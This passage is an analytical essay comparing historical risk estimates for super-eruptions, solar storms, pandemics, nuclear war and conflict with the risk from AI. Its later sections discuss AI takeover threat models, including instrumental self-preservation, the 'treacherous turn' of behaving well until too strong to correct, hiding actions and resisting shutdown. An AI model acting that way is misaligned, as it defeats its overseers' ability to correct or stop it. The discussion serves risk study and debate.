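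Today, a region with a bad harvest can usually import food, which many people in 1816 could not do, but imports help less when harvests fail everywhere at once. Noy and Uher cite research suggesting that a super-eruption could destroy one or more growing seasons and that the shortfall could easily exceed the world's food stocks. A single freezing night at the wrong time could ruin the Asian rice crop, and a temperature drop of 3–4 °C would end grain production in Canada. These predictions are about crops and trade, so geologists cannot check them by dating more eruptions.

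### How often severe solar storms happen

A solar storm begins when the Sun throws out charged particles and magnetic fields, which can disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives electric currents through long conductors such as power lines. Besides the Carrington Event of 1859, scientists have observed one storm of about the same power, in 1921. Researchers commonly call a storm of this size a 1-in-100-year event, which implies a probability of about 9.5% per decade.

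Other estimates differ widely. The science website BBVA OpenMind reports that in 2012 the solar scientist Pete Riley put the probability at around 12% per decade. Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, estimated between 0.46% and 1.88% per decade, with 95% confidence. At a constant rate, this would mean an average of one storm every 530 to 2,200 years.

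Moriña and colleagues studied the waiting times between storms above different intensity levels. They modeled these times with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of a new storm can rise or fall with the time since the last one. As they raised the intensity level, typical waiting times grew exponentially, while the shape of the distribution stayed about the same. They extended this pattern to storms as strong as the Carrington Event, so their estimate for the rarest storms, like estimates for the rarest eruptions, depends on a regularity found mostly in smaller events.

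Two such storms since 1859 are weaker evidence against their result than they may seem. People start the count in 1859 because of that year's storm, the Carrington Event, so the record was certain to contain at least one. At their rates, the probability of another in the 160 years between the Carrington Event and their paper is between 7% and 26%. The storm of 1921 therefore favours the higher estimates, but a single event cannot rule out the lower ones.

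Much older evidence comes from tree rings and ice cores. Energetic particles from space produce radioactive forms of carbon and other elements in the atmosphere, and wood and ice from around 775 and 993 contain unusual amounts of these. Noy and Uher cite research suggesting that the event of 775 was a solar flare 100 times as strong as the Carrington Event, but other researchers dispute its cause. One study estimated the probability of an event that powerful at 0.1–1% per year.

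Astronomers have also looked for such flares on other stars. A star similar to the Sun seems to produce one about every 800 years. Studying many stars gives researchers many more years of observation than the Sun alone, but these observations apply to the Sun only if it behaves like the other stars. Some astronomers think it does. Others argue that the Sun is less active than most of the stars in the sample, and that its rate might be ten times lower.

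These estimates seem to contradict each other. Moriña and colleagues' range works out at roughly 0.05–0.19% per year for a storm of Carrington size or larger, yet the estimate for events 100 times as powerful is 0.1–1%. The more powerful events cannot be more common than all events of Carrington size or larger. The studies most likely measure different things. Astronomers measure the energy of a flare, and tree rings record particles that reached the atmosphere, but the disturbance on the ground also depends on whether the material ejected by the Sun hits the Earth and how that material's magnetic field is aligned. A long record of flares is therefore only indirect evidence about the storms that threaten power grids.

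### What a severe storm would do now

Records of past solar storms are a poor guide to the harm a storm would do today because, as Baum pointed out, the harm depends on how much a society relies on electricity.

The main disagreement is about transformers, the large, expensive machines that change the voltage of electricity on the grid. In one study, John Kappenman estimated that a Carrington-size storm could put more than 200 large transformers in the United States at risk of permanent damage. By his estimate, about 130 million people would lose power, some for months or years, and full recovery would take four to ten years.

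The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, considered widespread damage of this kind unlikely. So did Cannon and colleagues in a report for Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering. They expected the voltage to become unstable and the system to collapse temporarily. If most of the equipment survived, operators could restart the grid fairly soon, and the economic cost would be modest.

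The storm of 1989 offers some support to both sides. It damaged transformers in several countries, as Kappenman's account would predict, but the blackout in Quebec lasted only hours. If damage rises steadily with a storm's strength, a storm three times as strong, like the Carrington Event, might still be manageable. But the 1989 storm would make the risk look too small if transformers fail in large numbers above some threshold it did not reach, and data from one storm cannot show which is true.

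Estimates of the economic loss depend mostly on assumptions about the blackout. A report for the insurance market Lloyd's considered a worst case with no spare transformers, in which 20–40 million Americans lose power for five months, and put the loss at $0.5–2.6 trillion. Another study assumed a year-long blackout and estimated a worldwide loss of up to $3.4 trillion, or 5.6% of global output. Neither figure is evidence against NERC's view that a long blackout is unlikely, because both assume that one happens.

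The same storm can also do very different amounts of harm depending on preparation. One study estimated that a 1-in-100-year storm would cost Britain £2.9 billion with existing forecasting and £0.9 billion with better forecasting.

Estimates of the chance of a Carrington-size storm range from 0.46% to 12% per decade, a factor of about 26. The disagreement about harm is larger, since a year-long blackout lasts nearly 1,000 times as long as a nine-hour one. Historical data can therefore bound the frequency of severe solar storms much better than the risk they pose. Centuries of extra storm records would narrow the frequency estimates, but engineers would still need to find out how much current a modern transformer can withstand and how many spares utilities keep to estimate the harm.

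## Pandemics and nuclear war: records that technology has partly outdated

Volcanoes erupt at about the same rate whatever people do, but people have changed how often new diseases appear, how fast they spread and how many patients survive. The historical record of pandemics is therefore long but partly out of date. The record for nuclear weapons covers just over eighty years, and engineered pandemics have almost no record at all.

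### How deadly past pandemics were

Historians disagree about how many people died even in the most famous pandemics. Estimates of the Black Death's global toll range from 5% to 14% of the population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 20 and 100 million people, or 1–5% of the world's population according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. The toll of the Justinian Plague, which struck the Mediterranean in the sixth century, is even harder to measure, because systematic records of deaths began only about a thousand years later. Losses in one region can be much higher than any of these global figures. The Center for Global Development's *Are We Entering a New Age of Pandemics?* puts the Black Death's toll in Europe at more than half the population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that European diseases killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas.

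Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, began their dataset in 1600, when public records were becoming more common, so it excludes the Justinian Plague and the Black Death. They found 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. For each of these they calculated an intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. The 1918 pandemic, with about 32 million deaths over three years, had an intensity of 5.7 per thousand per year. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted to know how diseases behave without the vaccines and effective treatments that ended many later epidemics.

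They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, as Rougier and colleagues did for eruptions. The best-fitting value of ξ, which sets the shape of the tail, was 1.40, compared with −0.026 for eruptions. On this curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is about one-fifth as likely. An eruption ten times as large is about one-eighth to one-eleventh as likely.

The difference matters for expected harm. Noy and Uher quote the economist Martin Weitzman, who described a race in the extreme tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damage rises. For epidemics, damage rises faster. If an epidemic that kills ten times as many people is only a fifth as likely, expected deaths roughly double with each tenfold increase in size. Most expected deaths then come from enormous epidemics, and the record contains very few of those.

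Marani and colleagues treated the shape of the curve as constant but let the number of epidemics per year change, because it had varied ninefold over the period. They estimated that a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur every 91 years on average at the rate of epidemics around 1918, and every 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate, with a 95% interval from 332 to 489. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, they estimated that the return period would fall to 127 years. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, they estimated a return period of 59 years at the present rate.

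The interval around the 400-year figure is too narrow to cover all the uncertainty because it applies to an intensity of exactly 5.7, which assumes that 32 million people died in 1918. On the same curve, a pandemic like the one in 1918 has a return period of about 290 years if the toll was 20 million, or about 900 years if it was 100 million.

A record's starting date can affect an estimate as much as the death toll does. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an influential estimate that outbreaks since 1918 have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year, adjusted for today's population. The 1918 pandemic alone raises that average almost tenfold. The record starts with its largest event, as do counts of solar storms that begin in 1859. The pandemic also struck before doctors had antibiotics, which can treat the bacterial pneumonia that often follows influenza, so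 the same virus might kill fewer people now.

### From a large pandemic to extinction

Extending the curve to human extinction gives an implausible result. At today's rate of emergence, an epidemic intense enough to kill everyone within a year would occur about once every 16,000 years. In a conference abstract on the same research, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population happens at least once every 12,000 years on average, assuming a vaccine takes a year to develop. But if people had always faced a 1 in 16,000 annual chance of extinction from disease, their chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been only about 4 in a million.

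One possible explanation is that the curve bends downwards somewhere beyond the largest epidemics on record. To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached, and no known human disease has done both. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins knew of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. They also cite a study of other species, which found that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

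The other explanation is that disease was less dangerous when people lived in small, scattered groups. A very lethal infection might kill one group and die out before it reached the next. If so, humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about a world of large cities and constant travel.

In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) argued that the probability of very large natural pandemics was more uncertain than the historical record or earlier analyses suggested. Earlier researchers had reasoned that such pandemics must be rare because the record contains almost none. Manheim objected that the record has selection biases and that the causes of pandemics have changed. In particular, a disease that would once have threatened only one area could now spread around the world through travel.

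Travel has become faster. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024), in *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, modelled the risk that ships would carry diseases across the oceans after Columbus's 1492 voyage opened new routes. On a slow crossing, an outbreak could end before the ship arrived. The MIT Press Reader's *A Complete History of Pandemics* notes that crossing the Atlantic took six days by liner in 1918 and now takes six hours by plane, less than the incubation period of most infections.

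But faster travel does not necessarily make the worst pandemics more likely. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a University of Oxford model in which frequent travel spreads mild strains of a disease. People who recover from a mild strain may have some immunity to a more dangerous related strain, so a connected population can be harder to devastate than an isolated one. This immunity would help much less against a pathogen unlike any already circulating. The outcome also depends on more than the pathogen. *Plague and lethal epidemics in the preindustrial world* concludes that the same pathogen behaved differently in different historical periods.

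Manheim's argument is therefore a reason to widen the range of estimates in both directions. It doesn't completely remove the survival bound, because anyone who claims the risk is high must also claim that modern conditions have greatly increased it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that the annual risk of extinction from natural disease would have to increase by a factor of 14 to 870 to reach 1 in 1,000, depending on which upper bound on past risk is used. These factors are minimums, because the true past risk may have been far below any of the bounds.

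Marani and colleagues considered smaller changes than this. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over more than three centuries, and they examined a threefold future increase. Modern conditions could also make each epidemic deadlier, so these figures don't refute a 1 in 1,000 estimate, but they leave a large part of it unexplained.

A more moderate claim still allows a useful bound. If modern conditions have made natural disease ten times more dangerous, the survival bound of 1 in 87,000 per year becomes 1 in 8,700, or about 1.1% per century. This is more than a hundred times Ord's estimate for natural pandemics, but only a third of his estimate for engineered ones. The factor of ten is a judgement, and the record can't limit the risk without one.

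### Engineered pandemics

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over the next century, more than 300 times his figure for natural pandemics. Humanity's survival so far is a reason to put the natural risk low, but not the engineered one. Ord based his engineered figure mainly on what biotechnology might make possible over the next hundred years, rather than on twentieth-century biological weapons. In the 2008 Oxford poll, the figure for engineered pandemics was only 40 times the figure for natural ones.

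Some of the steps that could lead to an engineered pandemic do have a record, such as laboratory accidents, which researchers can count. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which covered research on potentially pandemic pathogens. These pathogens spread easily between people and cause severe disease. Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would start a global pandemic.

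Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this range because Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. The result was a chance of 0.016% to 0.8% per year, or 1.6% to 55% per century if the rate stays constant. The factor of 50 between the two ends comes entirely from Gryphon's original range. The result does not include the added uncertainty from the doubling and the factor of four.

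These percentages are the chance of a pandemic, and most pandemics would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Gryphon estimated that a laboratory outbreak of an ordinary influenza virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people, which is similar to the toll in 1918. If the chance of a pandemic is at the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range, about 6% of such pandemics would have to destroy humanity's potential to match Ord's 1 in 30. If it is at the bottom, Ord's estimate is larger than the chance of any such pandemic. Both estimates can be right, because Ord's also covers weapons programmes and future technology, but then most of his risk must come from sources that the accident record does not cover.

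ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that leading states ran major biological weapons programmes. They also describe Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, which tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, although its successful attacks used a nerve agent. These cases show that a few groups want to cause mass death and have some ability to try. There are too few cases to give a reliable rate of deliberate attacks, and the rate would probably change as the necessary equipment became cheaper and easier to use.

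No historical record shows how deadly a pathogen that never existed in nature could be. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They thought such bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Marani and colleagues' curve cannot provide a probability for this, because every epidemic in their data came from an ordinary organism that immune systems had some chance of recognising.

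Critics think that 1 in 30 is far too high. If a few thousand people in one place could rebuild the population, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, directly or through the disorder that followed. It would need to be extremely lethal, spread before its victims showed symptoms, and work in every climate and against every immune system. A change that improves one of these properties may weaken another. Its makers would also struggle to test it in secret, and better biotechnology would help vaccine developers as well as weapon developers. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report, Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely.

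This argument is strong against a high probability of extinction but weaker against Ord's estimate, which also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation. A pathogen that killed far fewer people could still stop the supply of food, water and power, and whether the survivors would recover is a separate question. The argument also assumes that several obstacles are largely independent, but a capable state or a much more advanced technology might overcome many of them at once.

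### Eighty years without nuclear use in war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If we treat these 81 years as a record without an event, the survival bound gives an upper limit on the risk of nuclear war of 2.8% per year at the 10% threshold, which corresponds to 25% over a decade and 94% over a century. The record is therefore good evidence that nuclear war is unlikely in any given year, but it hardly limits the risk over the next hundred years.

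Near misses, which are events that went part of the way to a disaster before someone stopped them or they stopped by themselves, provide more information. The best-known example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Those odds can't describe a typical year, because even at one in three, the chance of getting through 81 years without war would be practically zero. They could still be right for 1962, since one year that dangerous lowers the chance of a peaceful record by only a third to a half.

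Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk, but this result assumes a 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. That assumption matters more than Kennedy's odds of war, and nobody has observed how a large nuclear war affects the human population. If the annual rate of nuclear war is at the 2.8% limit, a 0.1% chance gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 35,000, which lies between the two bounds that the paper drew from 200,000 years of survival. A 10% chance of extinction in a nuclear war would raise the annual risk to about 1 in 350, while a one-in-a-million chance would make it negligible.

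Researchers estimate the consequences of nuclear war mainly with climate models. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail, which is called nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one model in which a war between India and Pakistan kills more than 2 billion people and a war between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion. Another team predicted that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The hazard has also changed, because the number of warheads fell from more than 70,000 at its peak in the 1980s to about 12,500 by the count that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins used. They thought that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave people much less able to respond to other threats.

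### What six centuries of war deaths imply

War has a much longer record than nuclear weapons, and some analysts have extrapolated from it to the risk of extinction. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a 2024 forum post, uses estimates of the share of humanity that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000, including civilians and deaths from disease and starvation. In the worst year of the adjusted data, conflicts killed just under 1% of the world's population.

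The post fits many curves to these data, and the answer depends almost entirely on which curve is used and where it starts. It compares its results with an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare, who fitted a curve to a different dataset and found a 0.95% chance that war would cause extinction between 2023 and 2099.

| Method | Annual chance that war causes extinction |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile of 111 types of curve, deadliest 10% of years | about 1 in 20 |
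| Generalised Pareto curve, deadliest 10% of years | about 1 in 2,900 |
| Clare's Pareto curve, different dataset | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Pareto curve, years in which at least 0.1% of humanity died | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Pareto curve, deadliest 32 years | about 1 in 110 billion |

The highest result is clearly wrong, because at that rate humanity would have had about 4 chances in 100 trillion of surviving from 1400 to 2000. Humanity's survival over those six centuries does not show which of the other results is right, since even at Clare's rate the chance of surviving was about 93%.

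The author preferred the lowest figure because the deadliest years should be the best guide to even deadlier ones. In the data, once a year's deaths exceed about 0.1% of humanity, higher tolls become rare much faster, so a curve fitted only to the worst years falls very steeply. He thought this made sense because a war cannot kill more than the whole population. However, a limit at 100% does not explain why the curve bends at 0.1%, a thousand times lower.

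The tail also depends on a rough correction for missing deaths. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that they include only 3–5% of actual deaths in 1400 and nearly all by the late twentieth century, but warned that this was little better than a wild guess. The correction multiplies the recorded deaths of the Thirty Years' War by about 12 and moves the deadliest years from the two world wars to the early seventeenth century. The 32 deadliest years are also not independent observations, since one long war can account for many of them.

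The larger problem is whether wars before 1945 belong in the same record as a future nuclear war. The author replied that weapons improved greatly between 1400 and 2000 and that the data still suggest a tiny risk. He separately estimated the extinction risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 2 billion per year, some 9,000 times lower than the estimate he attributed to Ord. He argued that only extraordinary evidence could justify moving far from the historical pattern.

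His reply shows that better weapons do not automatically kill a higher share of people. But no war in the data involved two sides with large nuclear arsenals. In the model where 5 billion people die, a single war kills more than 60 times the share of humanity that died in war in the worst year since 1400. Such a war is almost impossible according to the curve, but the model describes what would happen if leaders used weapons that already exist. Historical war deaths are therefore useful for estimating how often countries fight and how wars usually escalate, but they are weak evidence about the largest war countries could now fight.

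### How much a short record can bound

The survival formula also shows that, at the 10% threshold, researchers need a record of about 2,200 years without an event to bound its chance at 10% per century. No modern technology is anywhere near that old. A shorter record can bound the risk over the next few years, as it does for nuclear war, if conditions stay about the same. It can also give good estimates of how often common steps toward a disaster occur, such as laboratory accidents. Researchers must then estimate how often those steps lead to the worst outcome, usually without having seen it happen.

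Noy and Uher contrasted AI with three hazards that historical data can help to assess, but the data is more useful for some hazards than for others. The rate of eruptions has stayed steady for 200,000 years. The rate of natural epidemics has changed severalfold in a few centuries, although their sizes still follow a regular curve. The long record of wars may no longer apply to the largest wars, and the short record of nuclear weapons includes no large nuclear exchange. For engineered pandemics, the record covers accidents and a few attempted attacks but provides little evidence about the pathogens that worry Ord most. Noy and Uher's category of "pandemics" therefore includes both natural pandemics, whose risk history can partly bound, and engineered pandemics, which are much closer to AI in this respect.

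## Whether AI is a different kind of hazard

Engineered pathogens are nearly as hard to assess from history as AI is, so a lack of records does not by itself make AI a new kind of hazard. People who think AI is a new kind of hazard point instead to how it would cause harm. The American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made an early version of this case in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He argued that people defeated lions and wolves by inventing weapons that no other species had, not by having better teeth and claws. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that AI does not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine or energy, because sufficiently advanced AI could start doing its own engineering, which a skyscraper cannot do at any height.

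Bostrom developed the argument more systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concluded that building such AI would almost certainly lead to human extinction. These writers attribute several unusual properties to AI, but some of the older hazards share them.

### Planning around defences

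An eruption follows the same physics whatever defences people have built, but an AI system with a goal could study those defences and look for a gap. Suppose that a disaster can happen in ten equally likely ways and people block nine of them. This removes 90% of the risk if the hazard takes one of the ten at random, but it may remove almost none if the hazard can search for the way that remains open.

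*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises Bostrom's two reasons for expecting dangerous goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that acquiring resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off or because their bodies could be turned into paperclips.

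The two theses explain why a system might behave like this, but not how likely it is to do so. Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring motive from ability alone. In his example, a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He wrote that people make the same mistake when they assume, without further argument, that an AI able to wipe out humanity would decide to do so. He also thought that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, which makes predictions about AI in general risky.

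Yudkowsky and Soares looked for the source of an AI's motives in how developers make current systems. Developers train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand, so they cannot choose its goals precisely. Briefly's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone*, a critic's outline of their book, describes the next step as superintelligent computers developing wants of their own. Imprecise training makes unintended goals more likely, but their conclusion also requires those goals to conflict with human survival and the system to be powerful enough to prevail.

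Human enemies plan around defences too. The Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, and a terrorist group could release a pathogen where hospitals were least prepared. The pathogen does not plan, although natural selection can favour variants that escape a vaccine. Planning therefore separates AI from volcanoes and solar storms more clearly than from war or terrorism. When people misuse AI, a human is still planning, but an AI outside human control would do its own planning and might be better at it than anyone trying to stop it.

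The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios also pointed to recent cases of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, acting autonomously and maliciously. These incidents are far from showing that AI could defeat organised opposition.

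### Preventing recovery

An eruption or a war may leave survivors in terrible conditions, but it does not then oppose their efforts to rebuild, whereas an AI system that had taken control could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophes that allow eventual recovery from existential ones, which do not, and stresses that humanity cannot learn from an existential mistake. Death tolls are a poor measure of this difference, since Europe recovered from the Black Death, while people who survived Ord's main AI scenario might never regain control.

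Some other hazards might also prevent recovery. Mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and persist if nothing in nature kept them in check. The soot from a nuclear war would eventually leave the atmosphere, but the survivors might be too few and too poor to withstand the next natural disaster. Grey and Segerie also count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. Human dictators grow old and depend on soldiers who may refuse to obey, but an AI system might have neither weakness.

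AI systems run on power stations and data centres that people maintain. Until machines can do that work, an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop running. But it could keep people alive and under its control, so this dependence protects better against extinction than against permanent subjection.

### Growing capability

RAND (2024) assessed whether the risk from six hazards was likely to change over the next decade, and expected it to stay constant for super-volcanoes and asteroids. AI companies, in contrast, are working to make their systems more capable, and useful skills can also be dangerous. Grey and Segerie point out that a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself.

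Weapons designers have increased capability on purpose too. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one more than 3,000 times as powerful. Nobody has tested a larger one, and the number of warheads has fallen sharply since the 1980s. Deliberate growth can therefore stop when people no longer see a use for more capability, but companies that sell AI have a continuing reason to improve their products.

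AI could also help develop its own successors. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces this idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would find still more improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. A more powerful bomb does not help anyone design the next one. Better laboratory tools do help biologists make better tools, but the pathogens they study do not. How fast AI could improve in this way depends on what limits progress. More intelligence would help if good ideas are scarce, but much less if researchers are waiting for new chips or for experiments that take months.

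### Choices and benefits

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on decisions that people have yet to make, and an estimate of that chance can influence those decisions. An estimate of the chance of a super-eruption does not change that chance, because people can reduce only the harm from an eruption. Noy and Uher still think preparation matters so much that insurers are wrong to call disasters "acts of God".

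Suppose the risk from AI would be 30% if nobody worried about it, and every 10 percentage points of risk that an expert announces prompt enough caution to lower the real risk by 5 points. An expert who announces 30% brings the risk down to 15%, and one who announces zero leaves it at 30%. The forecast is accurate only if the expert announces 20%, because the resulting caution lowers the risk from 30% to 20%. People's reaction could also increase the danger, for instance if a government decided that AI was too powerful to let a rival build it first.

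Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens share this problem, because warnings about them have led to both treaties and arms races. One way to reduce it is to estimate what would happen under a stated condition, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were almost certain of that outcome if anyone built superintelligent AI, and they wrote the book to persuade people not to build it.

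AI also differs from natural hazards in its benefits. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) linked machine intelligence to unprecedented opportunities and risks. Biotechnology produces vaccines as well as pathogens, and some strategists credit nuclear weapons with preventing large wars, but AI might help with a wider range of problems. Yudkowsky thought AI could be a powerful solution to other existential risks, which is why his title includes both "positive" and "negative".

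The change in total risk is therefore the figure that matters for a decision about AI. On Ord's estimates, AI that halved the risk from engineered pandemics would remove about 1.7 percentage points, a sixth of the 10 points he assigns to AI itself. AI might also raise the pandemic risk by helping attackers. Its benefits also make the danger harder to avoid, because they would tempt countries to break any treaty that restricted AI, as Yudkowsky and colleagues recognised.

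| Property | Super-eruptions and solar storms | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons | AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans around defences | No | Attackers can; the pathogen only evolves | Governments can | Yes, if it has goals and enough ability |
| Prevents recovery | No | Possibly, if it persists in the environment | Not directly, but survivors are weaker | Yes, if it can keep control |
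| Capability grows by design | No | Yes | Yes, though arsenals have shrunk | Yes, and AI may speed up its own development |
| Probability depends on choices | No, only the harm does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comes with large benefits | No | Yes, through biotechnology | Disputed | Yes, possibly including lower risk from other hazards |

Misuse of AI fits the columns for pathogens and nuclear weapons better than the last column. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe three routes to a global catastrophe through AI, and two involve older dangers. AI could make war more destructive or more likely to escalate, and it could speed up dangerous research in fields such as biology. Only the third route, loss of control, requires an AI system that plans independently.

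### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not rule out that it could transform the economy. They intend the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

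Their prediction depends on the gap between what a system can do in a laboratory and what people let it do in the world. New technology spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work. According to an account of their argument in Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, buying more chips is not enough to speed this up.

Slow adoption gives people time to notice failures. Applying this to the paperclip example, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system must do well at less important decisions before people let it make important ones, and that a system that took its instructions so literally would fail at that earlier stage. They also argued that people can control a system without first making sure that its goals match people's goals, for instance by monitoring it and limiting its access.

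Bostrom had already described how a system might pass the tests. If it understood that people would correct any bad behaviour, it could behave well until it was too strong for them to stop. He called this a treacherous turn. Good results on small tasks would then show the system's abilities, but not how it would behave with more power. A more intelligent paperclip machine would understand its instructions but could still have the wrong goal.

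Another reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputed several assumptions behind the normal view. It rejected the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that control without alignment is enough, and that superintelligence is meaningless or close to impossible. Much of this dispute is about how much warning people will get. Engineers can learn from accidents if AI spreads over decades, as they did with electricity, but they may have few accidents to learn from if a system can gain wide influence within a year or two of its invention.

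Narayanan and Kapoor favoured resilience as the main policy, meaning measures that help society withstand many kinds of harm. They thought that drastic restrictions aimed at superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They argued that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The comparison is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but not to expect that unforeseen developments will be mild.

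Slow average adoption also gives little protection when only a few users are dangerous. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thought that Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market would be unrecognisable in 2035, but considered biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. A terrorist group that wants AI's help with a pathogen does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise their work around it. Gradual adoption can also create new risks, as when the spread of electricity left society vulnerable to solar storms that had previously done almost no harm.

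The normal view also does not imply that history can supply a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for history to do so. They therefore agree with Noy and Uher about the limits of the historical evidence, but reject much of the case that AI is a new kind of hazard.

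### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2023, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recounts, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics and nuclear war depend heavily on human decisions, as AI does. But the signatories compared only the priority that these risks deserve, and did not claim that the hazards work in the same way or are equally likely.

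Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, found pandemics and nuclear war more real and tangible than extinction from AI, and proposed a study of whether AI could kill everyone. He described the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They did not consider whether AI would try to kill everyone.

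The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, it could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were a more serious threat, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, easily enough to rebuild the population. Vermeer thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but that AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team concluded that it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

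The third route was to heat the planet deliberately. Carbon dioxide would not heat it enough, but industry can already make much stronger greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team accepted that this was a true extinction threat and might refute its hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

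An AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: extinction as its objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and a way to keep running without humans. Vermeer concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he thought it plausible that someone could create AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and the team did not estimate how likely that was. The study therefore identifies obstacles to extinction but does not put an upper bound on its probability. An AI system could also combine the routes. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived.

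The first requirement is open to dispute. On Bostrom's account, a system could cause extinction without aiming for it. It could produce the gases for some other purpose, hide the work because people would stop it, and be indifferent to what happened to them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a similar case, in which a system changes the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard for human survival. Extinction would be a side effect of an action the system intended.

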